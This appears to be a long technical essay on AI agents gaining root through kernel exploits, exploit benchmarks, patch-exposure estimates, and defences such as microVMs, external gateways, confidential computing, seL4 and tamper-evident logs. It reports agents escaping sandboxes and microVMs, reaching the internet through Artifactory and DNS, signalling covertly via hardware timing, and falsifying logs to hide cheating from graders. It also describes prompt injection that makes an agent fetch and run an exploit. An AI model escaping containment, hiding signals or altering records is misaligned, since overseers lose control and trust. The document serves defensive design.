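The result is hard to dismiss because the exploits worked, gaining root on test machines. A long list of suspicious code would only have added to the pile of automated reports that Tarreau described. The test machines ran a standard Linux distribution with its security protections on, so the result applies to ordinary computers. It applies less directly to a command inside a tight sandbox, which can't reach every part of the kernel that an ordinary program can.

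OpenAI also examined a sample of 166 exploits and found at least ten techniques that were new to the outside experts it consulted. Monitoring software that looks for known techniques might therefore miss some of these attacks.

A similar run in July, with the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, found 166 flaws for $513,690, or about $3,090 each. The October run cost 2.4 times as much and found 5.7 times as many, even though developers had spent another three months fixing the kernel. At July's cost per flaw, October's budget would have covered about 390 flaws, so extra spending can't explain most of the increase. OpenAI may have improved the system around the model as well as the model itself.

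An attacker needs to find only one flaw and doesn't have to patch it. The average price doesn't show what finding that flaw would cost, since a search may cover a lot of code before it finds anything. But the attacker pays for the search once and can then use the exploit on every machine that has the flaw. $1,280 spread over as many machines as the Nx attack compromised is about $1.19 per machine.

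### Earlier measurements

Some months before OpenAI's October run, the best models exploited only a small share of the kernel flaws that researchers gave them. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in May on 898 cases built from real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in Chromium's JavaScript engine, and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent received a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it, and had two hours to turn this into an attack that retrieved a secret it had no permission to read.

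The researchers switched off the models' safety filters, and in the main experiment they also switched off standard defences in the target. They then repeated the successful cases with those defences on. The kernel defences were loading it at an unpredictable place in memory and restricting ordinary programs' use of user namespaces.

| Model | All successes, of 898 | Kernel successes, of 193 | Kernel successes with defences on |
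|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 12 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 22 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The best result on the kernel was only 22 of 193 (11%), and the defences cut that to 4%. A reader of this table in May could have concluded that it would be safe for a while to assume that an attacker without root could not get it.

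The scores left out some of the danger, though, because a success counted only if the agent used the flaw it had been given. GPT-5.5 retrieved the secret in 210 cases but used a different flaw in 90 of them, and a real attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked. The time limit also affected the results. When the researchers allowed six hours, Claude Mythos Preview kept solving new cases well after the second hour, while Claude Opus 4.6 stopped making progress within 30 minutes. On the other hand, some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, so even a perfect attacker might score well below 898.

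These scores can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 948 flaws. The agents in ExploitGym had two hours to exploit a particular flaw, whereas OpenAI's agents could search the kernel for any flaws they could exploit and had over a million dollars to spend. An attacker trying to get into Alice's laptop is closer to the position of OpenAI's agents, because they can choose which flaw to use, though they usually have less money.

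There is less evidence on other operating systems. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave older models the description and patch for known flaws in Linux and Windows. They asked for one building block of an exploit, such as the ability to write to a chosen place in the kernel's memory, rather than root access. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 14 of 25 Linux tasks but only 1 of 20 Windows tasks. With a sample attack program to start from, it solved 23 Linux tasks and 8 Windows tasks. The Windows tasks differed in tools, targets and source code availability, so the gap doesn't show that Windows is safer. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview produced privilege escalation exploits on Linux and other operating systems without human help.

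Jang and colleagues also show how much a single attempt can understate the risk. Working from the sample programs, GPT-5.4 solved between 8 and 13 of the 25 Linux tasks in each of five further runs, but it solved 21 of them at least once. The higher figure applies to an attacker who can retry after a failure, unless the failures crash the machine and somebody investigates.

Other boundaries besides root on a laptop are also at risk. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6-Cyber broke the isolation of an ordinary virtual machine three times, including after an engineer had updated the software. In the July 2026 incident mentioned earlier, OpenAI's agents gained root inside the company's research systems.

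### How much of the time a published flaw is open

Most attackers can wait until someone publishes a flaw, rather than search for flaws themselves, and then attack machines whose owners haven't installed the patch. Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw, shows how little skill this can take. According to the security company Bugcrowd, an AI system built by the company Theori found it in about an hour from a single prompt. A public 732-byte exploit works on Ubuntu, Amazon Linux, and Red Hat and SUSE distributions.

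A simple model gives a feel for how often a machine would be open to such an attack. Suppose usable flaws become public at random, at an average rate r, and Alice's machine takes a time d to receive each patch. At any given moment, the machine is exposed if at least one flaw became public during the preceding period of length d. The average number of flaws in such a period is rd. For events that happen at random, the chance of having none in the period is exp(−rd), so

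share of time exposed = 1 − exp(−rd)

If three flaws become public in six weeks, r is 0.5 per week. If each patch takes two weeks to arrive, rd is 1, and the machine is exposed about 63% of the time. Other rates and patching times give very different percentages.

| Time to install a patch | Three flaws a year | Three flaws in six weeks | Six flaws in six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1% | 7% | 13% |
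| 1 week | 6% | 39% | 63% |
| 2 weeks | 11% | 63% | 86% |
| 4 weeks | 21% | 86% | 98% |

Only the product of r and d matters, so halving the patching time helps as much as halving the number of flaws. Alice can't do much about how many flaws researchers publish, but she can install updates every day. If researchers publish three flaws in six weeks, cutting her patching time from two weeks to one day reduces her exposure from 63% to 7%.

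The model assumes that every flaw affects Alice's machine and that a working exploit is available on the day of publication. Both assumptions make the estimate too high. The model also assumes that flaws appear independently and at a steady rate, but they probably come in clusters, because one discovery leads other researchers to examine similar code. Clustered flaws leave the machine exposed for less time than the same number spread out, since their patching periods overlap. Variation in patching time doesn't affect the estimate, as long as d is the average.

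The omission that worries me less than it should worry a bank is the unpublished flaw.

The formula leaves out any flaws that attackers know about but nobody has published, so its estimate can be far too low for a target that attracts well-funded attackers. The estimate is also very imprecise because, even if every assumption held, three flaws in six weeks would be compatible with a true exposure from about 19% to 95% (a 95% confidence interval). The formula gives the share of time when an attack could succeed, not the chance that anyone attacks.

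### Whether defenders can stay ahead

The search produced 948 proposed patches along with its 948 exploits, and attackers can't use a fixed flaw against an updated machine. Human researchers reviewed the findings before OpenAI sent them on, starting with the most serious. The run and its analysis took ten days. By the end, 61 of the flaws had fixes in the kernel, another 43 had patches in preparation, and developers were publicly discussing 299 more. Linux developers did some of this work independently.

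Fixing 61 kernel flaws in ten days is fast, but they are only 6% of the total. If the three groups don't overlap, 545 were still pending. Public discussion can also show attackers where to look before a fix is ready.

A fix in the kernel's source code then has to reach Alice's machine. Trail of Bits found that an older, stable Linux distribution lacked fixes that the original developers had already made, sometimes because nobody had recognised the bug as a security problem. The engineer recommends assuming that any system without rapid updates is vulnerable.

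How much bulk patching helps depends on whether defenders and attackers find the same flaws. Suppose an attacker's model could find n flaws in the kernel, and defenders have fixed a share f of all kernel flaws. If the fixes were unrelated to which flaws the model can find, the chance that at least one of its flaws survives would be 1 − fⁿ. For a model that can find 166, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, that chance would be 81% if defenders had fixed 99% of flaws and 15% if they had fixed 99.9%.

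That calculation is too pessimistic, because a stronger model will probably find most of the flaws a weaker one can, and defenders who get the stronger model first can fix those. OpenAI had such a head start when it used GPT-6 Cyber before releasing it. The advantage lasts only if the patches reach people's machines before attackers get a comparable model. The jump from 166 flaws to 948 also suggests that each new model may find many that the previous one missed.

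Limiting how much of the kernel an attacker can reach can protect against flaws that nobody has found yet. Copy Fail didn't affect programs running in gVisor, which puts a substitute kernel between a program and the host, or in Firecracker, a minimal system for running virtual machines. Owners whose machines already blocked programs from using the affected part of the kernel could patch at their normal pace, while Bugcrowd advised those whose machines exposed it to untrusted code to act within 24 hours. GPT-5.6-Cyber also failed to escape from Firecracker in the Trail of Bits test, although it crashed the machine and might have succeeded with more time.

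### Careless, injected and skilled agents

Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Root access increases the damage any agent could do. How likely an agent is to get root varies much more, and depends on what is driving the agent.

A careless agent may delete the wrong folder or overwrite a week's work, but it does so with Alice's permissions, and it is very unlikely to produce a working kernel exploit by accident. Assuming that this agent won't gain root is still reasonable, as long as Alice's account can't become root with one command. The assumption would be less reasonable for a highly capable agent that tries to get around "permission denied" errors to finish its task.

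With an injected agent, it matters whether the attacker can run code or only supply text. An attacker who can only supply text, and who needs the model to write the exploit, will usually fail if the model is weak. In tests by Jang and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.5 and Gemma 4 31B solved none of the 45 tasks when they weren't given a sample program. With one, they solved at most 2 of the 25 Linux tasks. Safety filters can stop stronger models too. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on, the filters blocked every exploit attempt by GPT-5.5 under the standard prompt, 88% of them before the agent had used a tool.

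But a weak model gives little protection if the agent has a shell. An attacker can prepare an exploit program with a much stronger model, then plant text that instructs the agent to download and run it. The agent needs no knowledge of kernels to do this, and a filter that looks for exploit development may detect only a routine installation. The exposure estimate therefore applies in full to the unprivileged attacker, however weak the agent's model is. Bugcrowd accordingly put sandboxes that run AI-generated code in its highest risk group for Copy Fail, along with build servers that several projects share.

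If Alice installs updates within a day and her sandbox blocks the parts of the kernel her agent doesn't need, an attacker relying on published flaws usually won't find one that works. She is still exposed to an attacker who has bought or found an unpublished flaw. For a maintainer whose library reaches thousands of machines, that attacker is worth planning for, because the possible gain easily exceeds $1,280.

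Installing every published patch doesn't guarantee that an agent stays unprivileged, because a skilled agent can look for flaws itself. It needs time, computing power and a reason to try, and an injection could supply the reason. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 in Codex and Claude Mythos Preview in Claude Code, which developers also use for everyday work. The test differed from an ordinary session only in the filters and access rules around the models. Some of the agents concluded that their assigned flaw was unusable and began auditing the source code for another. They had instructions to attack, but an equally persistent agent with a different goal could also search for flaws.

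A designer should assume that an attacker can get root on the machine running this kind of agent, and should use hardware or other machines which that root access doesn't control to hold anything that must survive an attack.

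## Defences that hold against an attacker with root

An attacker's control depends on which system they have root on. If Alice's agent runs in a virtual machine (the guest) on her laptop (the host), root in the guest gives the attacker the guest's accounts, files and kernel, but not the laptop's. Root on the host normally gives them the guest as well. If Alice rents the machine from a cloud operator, an intruder in the operator's systems may control the host, the network around it and the service that issues its credentials.

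| Where the attacker has root | Defences that fail | What can replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the guest | Sandboxes, separate accounts, brokers, logs and backups in the guest | Limits enforced by the host or another machine, with credentials kept outside the guest |
| On the host | The same defences on the host, and usually the boundary around each guest | Limits enforced by other machines, or confidential computing for the guest |
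| In the cloud operator's systems | Also the operator's gateways, network rules and credential service | Confidential computing, with keys and checks held outside that operator |

A signature from Alice's phone, checked by npm itself, still protects a release in all three cases.

### Virtual machines and microVMs

An attacker with root inside a guest can rewrite the guest's kernel, but the hypervisor keeps a second set of memory tables that the guest can't change. The processor looks up every address the guest uses in those tables, so even a hostile guest kernel can reach only the memory assigned to it. The hypervisor usually also imitates the guest's devices, such as its disk and network card. On Linux, KVM, part of the host's kernel, manages the guest's processor and memory, while an ordinary program such as QEMU imitates the devices.

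A useful guest virtual machine and its host share KVM, the emulated devices, a network connection and some way to move files in and out. A flaw in any of these may let an attacker escape. Trail of Bits tested GPT-5.6-Cyber on an ordinary virtual machine, where the goal was to read a file on the host. The agent's first attack used a recently published flaw in the host's kernel and crashed the machine. Its second attack combined two flaws in libslirp, a library that connects guests to the network. An engineer then rebuilt QEMU with only the features the guest needed. This time the agent chained two flaws in KVM, one in QEMU and one in libslirp, three of which were previously unknown.

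Limiting what the guest and the host's services could access blocked some attacks. The agent found a memory flaw in QEMU's graphics code but couldn't exploit it because the guest had no display. It also found a flaw in the host's printing service, which it could reach through the guest's network connection, but the host's AppArmor rules blocked that service from accessing the file the agent was targeting.

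A microVM, such as those Firecracker runs, is a virtual machine that emulates very few devices, which leaves less code to attack. Podala Narasimha describes isolating agent-written code in a cluster with either gVisor, which provides a substitute kernel, or Kata Containers, which runs each workload in a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel. Both are stronger than an ordinary container. However, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that some of OpenAI's own agents escaped microVMs by chaining several bugs.

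Suppose Alice starts a new virtual machine for each task, gives it a copy of her project and no tokens, and deletes it afterwards. Code running as the agent can already read and change that copy, so root adds little to what the attacker can steal. Root does make it easier to attack the hypervisor, because the virtual machine's kernel can send requests to emulated devices that ordinary programs can't. But deleting the virtual machine also removes anything the attacker installed in it.

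Deleting the guest doesn't clean the files Alice keeps, so a hostile build script can still harm her laptop if she copies it back and runs it. GPT-5.6-Cyber worked for roughly 12 hours at a stretch in the Trail of Bits test, so a one-hour time limit would hinder an agent that has to discover its own escape, but an attacker who brings a finished exploit may need only seconds.

### Moving enforcement to another machine

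Root on one machine doesn't let an attacker change the rules on another. A designer can therefore send all of an agent's traffic through a gateway on a separate machine, which restricts where each request can go.

An incident involving OpenAI's systems tested such a barrier in July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report, two agents independently gained root in the virtual machine around their test sandbox. One then tried to reach the internet, and the outbound network controls blocked it. It got out by exploiting Artifactory, a server that supplied software packages to the sandboxes. The barrier met the first condition for an adequate defence, because root hadn't given the agent control of the network rules, but not the second, because the agent could get around those rules through a service it was allowed to contact.

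Podala Narasimha's design uses network rules that allow the agent to reach only the cluster's name-lookup (DNS) service, the gateway to its tools and one language model. Tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials and make the changes. Even the permitted services need careful configuration. Constantin reports that in September an OpenAI model reached the internet during training through a badly configured DNS server.

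Clusters often apply network rules in the kernel of the machine that hosts the agent, where root on the host can change them but root inside a guest can't. A firewall on separate equipment protects against both, as long as the host holds no password for managing that firewall.

Another machine can issue credentials as well as enforce network rules. It might give a guest a credential that works for a single task and expires when the task ends. An attacker with root on the guest can steal this credential but can't use it to obtain credentials for other tasks. OpenAI's sandboxes shared one Artifactory credential instead. In June, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to turn it into an administrator's credential. OpenAI later removed the shared credential from new workloads.

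For the most sensitive work, a designer can give each task its own physical host. An attacker who escapes from the guest and gains root on the host then finds no other task's data there. Separate hosts also make it harder for hijacked agents to communicate secretly. According to Constantin, agents in OpenAI's tests signalled to one another across isolated machines through the timing of shared hardware.

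### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant for cases where the attacker controls the cloud operator's systems, so a gateway run by the operator doesn't help. In both AMD's version, SEV-SNP, and Intel's, TDX, the processor encrypts a guest's memory with a key that the host can't read. SEV-SNP also keeps a table of which guest owns each page of memory, and the processor checks it to stop the host from altering those pages. In TDX, a small module signed by Intel manages the guest's private memory, in a processor mode that the hypervisor can't enter.

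Alice also needs evidence that the operator started the right software. The hardware computes a digest of what it loaded into the guest at launch, called a measurement, and signs a report containing that measurement. The cloud version of Ganesan's Agent Authenticator relies on this measurement, so an attacker who changes the guest's software image doesn't receive the agent's keys.

Confidential computing does not confine the agent. It encrypts the guest's memory to protect the guest from the host, but an agent's designer usually wants to protect the host, and everyone else, from the guest. Suppose hidden text leads Alice's agent to run an exploit and gain root inside a confidential guest. The launch measurement doesn't change, because it covers only the software loaded at launch. The agent can then use any keys the guest has already received. The attack may also be harder to investigate from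 the host, which cannot read the guest's memory.

The host can still stop the guest or cut off its network. For finer control that doesn't depend on the host, a designer can put the policy checks in a second guest, as Airlock (Abdollahi et al.) does.

### An agent team on a verified kernel

Virtual machines and confidential guests usually run Linux, a large kernel in which researchers keep finding flaws. Alhindi's *Taming AI Agents with seL4* explores using the seL4 kernel instead, which has about 10,000 lines of code. Machine-checked proofs show that seL4's code matches its specification and that the kernel stops a program from changing or learning anything without permission.

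seL4 has no equivalent of root's general authority over other programs. A program can act only through capabilities, each of which is an unforgeable reference to one object together with the rights to use it. The kernel stores them in memory that no program can access. Alhindi puts every agent and every tool in its own compartment and gives each agent a capability for each tool function it needs. A tool call then works as follows:

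1. The agent calls the function through its capability.
2. The kernel checks the capability and refuses the call if the agent doesn't hold it.
3. The kernel passes the call to the tool with a badge, a number that identifies the calling compartment and that the caller can't change.
4. The tool carries out the request and records which compartment made it.

The badge solves part of a problem that Ganesan's daemon and Commey's broker have on ordinary systems, where several programs share a user account. On seL4, the badge always identifies the compartment calling a tool, but it doesn't show whether an attacker controls that compartment.

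Agents exchange work through pairs of memory regions. One agent writes tasks to the first region, which the other can only read, and the second region carries replies back with those permissions reversed. The kernel gives each agent its own budget of processor time and counts a tool's work against the budget of the agent that called it. A hijacked agent that floods a tool with requests uses up its own time, and a supervisor can stop it without stopping the others.

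Because the designer fixes all these permissions before the system starts, a program can check a whole team in advance. Alhindi's check applies the Rule of Two to the team as a whole. It labels each tool function U if it returns untrusted text, P if it returns private data, and C if it changes something or sends data out. It then traces where text can travel between agents. Let R(U) be the agents that untrusted text can reach, R(P) those that private data can reach, and F(a) the functions that agent a can call. The team is unsafe if

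∃ a ∈ R(U) ∩ R(P) such that F(a) includes a function labelled C

Four of the five agents in the invoice-handling team failed this test. The check found the route from a supplier's email to the bank's list of payees before the team handled any invoices.

Alhindi tested an attacker who can run any code in an agent's compartment by replacing the model with the script that had succeeded in 248 of 249 cases when every tool was available. When only the tools each task needed were available, the kernel blocked 181 of those 248 attacks (73%).

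This is a better measure of the kernel's protection than the fall from 48% to 7% with a real model. In those runs, 358 attacks succeeded when the agent had every tool. With fewer tools, the kernel stopped 233 by refusing a call they needed, and 35 still succeeded. The other 90 failed even though the kernel refused nothing they needed, for instance because the model ignored the hidden instruction that time, which wouldn't stop an attacker running code.

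The proofs don't cover the prototype. Alhindi used a debugging build on an emulated Arm computer, with a scheduler outside the verified configuration. The software that sets up the compartments isn't yet verified either. The proofs also assume a correct start-up and exclude timing leaks, which matter in practice because OpenAI's agents used timing to signal to one another.

Outside seL4, a relay on the host holds the key for the language model and handles every conversation. An attacker with root on that host could take the key, read the conversations or alter the emulated computer itself. Alhindi suggests moving the relay into a Linux guest on seL4. An attacker with root in that guest could still take the key and read the conversations, but seL4 would keep the attacker out of the other compartments.

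### Action records that show tampering

If a designer can't stop a privileged attacker, it may still be possible to show that one interfered. Ganesan's daemon writes a record each time it signs or refuses a request, stating which agent asked, whose mandate applied, what the action was and what happened. It signs the records and links them in a chain. In symbols,

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the latest record, H is a function that produces a short digest, and hᵢ₋₁ is the digest after the previous record. Changing an old record changes every later digest.

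A chain kept only on Alice's laptop wouldn't stop an attacker with root, who could alter a record and recompute everything after it. The daemon therefore includes the latest digest in every login, so npm and other services each keep a copy. It also periodically registers digests with a public log. If the attacker deletes the record of a malicious upload after a later login has sent npm a digest that covers it, the rebuilt chain won't match the digest npm holds. The daemon also changes its signing key regularly, in a way that prevents someone who captures the current key from signing records for earlier periods.

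None of this prevents the upload. Ganesan calls the records "tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof", because an administrator can stop the daemon. Regular signed messages show that the daemon is running, so stopping it leaves a gap in those messages. The gap doesn't reveal what the attacker did, and the attacker could also delete records that no outside copy covers yet.

A more careful attacker might leave the daemon running, or replace it with a version that keeps sending the regular messages but records false actions. The chain would then look intact. Alice could detect this by comparing the chain with npm's own list of logins, but only for actions that involved npm. The daemon doesn't observe changes to local files. The runtime can report them, but the design labels those entries as coming from the runtime because the daemon can't verify them.

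OpenAI's incident gives some evidence for keeping records elsewhere. Its models sometimes tried to erase or falsify their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. OpenAI also observed attempts to alter the record of the models' tool use, but found that none had changed the logs shown to its graders and monitors.

Records can also limit later damage if something acts on them. In Ganesan's design, a broken chain revokes the agent's credential, which would stop the next malicious upload but not one made before anyone noticed the break.

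### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

OpenAI has since adopted many of these measures for its own research. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stronger sandboxes for code that models write and for software that a model's output might compromise. The company also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back accounts' permanent permissions. It designed its new network controls so that breaking into one workload or supporting service wouldn't be enough to reach the internet.

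According to the technical report on the incident, high-risk code must run in virtual-machine sandboxes, with one layer of network controls at the sandbox and an independent layer in the surrounding cluster. Further controls are meant to stop a compromised workload from changing its own network boundary. OpenAI is also adding tripwires to catch intruders and building tools to halt whole groups of tests at once.

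OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a small unit of text) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more compute. The most serious alerts go to staff, who should pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the July breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That estimate benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI expanded the monitoring after learning how the breach happened.

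These changes didn't prevent the DNS failure on 20 September, after which OpenAI paused its most advanced training until 1 October. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, announced that frontier training would run offline. Models now use a stored copy of the web, though some outside connections remain so that the tests can run and staff can monitor.

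OpenAI then had its strongest models attack the new arrangement. The models found the microVM escapes and timing signals, and OpenAI sent fixes to the developers of Kata Containers, gVisor, Linux and Moby, the open-source project behind Docker. According to Constantin, OpenAI said the agents found no easy escape that its monitors would miss, but the company expects future models to find flaws it doesn't know about.

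By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). This is a sensible response to the July failure, because a monitor that reads the model's activity doesn't depend on the machine where the model's code runs. The monitor may still miss an attack that looks like ordinary work.

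### Costs in speed, compatibility and labour

The defences burden their users in different ways.

| Defence | Speed | Compatibility | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable virtual machine or microVM | Each guest needs time to start and memory for its own kernel | Runs most Linux software, though a microVM lacks some devices | Update the host quickly and prepare clean guests |
| gVisor | Slows programs that make many system calls | Some programs need features that its substitute kernel lacks | Configure it and check that programs work |
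| Gateway on another machine | Adds a network trip to each request | Tools have to send their requests through it | Maintain its rules and secure every service it allows |
| Confidential computing | Adds work when data moves between guest and host | Needs a suitable processor and guest system | Keep the list of expected measurements current |
| seL4 | Alhindi didn't measure it | Most agent frameworks won't run unchanged | Write tools for seL4 and define every permission |
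| Monitoring by other models | Uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks | Needs access to the model's internal activity and tool calls | Have staff available to investigate alerts |

The 20% is OpenAI's average, and it varies a lot between workloads. At that rate, monitoring would add about $200 to a job that uses $1,000 of computing power. Testing the defences also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI's agents used hundreds of billions of tokens to attack its new training environment.

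Designers can hide some of the delay of starting virtual machines by starting them before anyone needs them. Podala Narasimha recommends this for clusters that give every session a new sandbox, though the waiting machines use memory. On seL4, an agent waits far longer for the language model than for a call between compartments, so the kernel's checks probably add little to its total running time.

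Compatibility is a bigger obstacle on seL4. Alhindi had to write the agents' control loop in MicroPython, a small version of Python, and the tools as small C programs. A generator turns a short policy file into the full system description, which saves the designer much of the work. The five-agent team needed 22 compartments, including those for drivers and networking, with 43 channels between them. Running existing agent software in a Linux guest on seL4 would be easier but would give up some of the guarantees.

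The largest reported drawback for OpenAI was delay. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. Many other workloads using its upcoming Astra model were also waiting for engineers to move them to the new environment.
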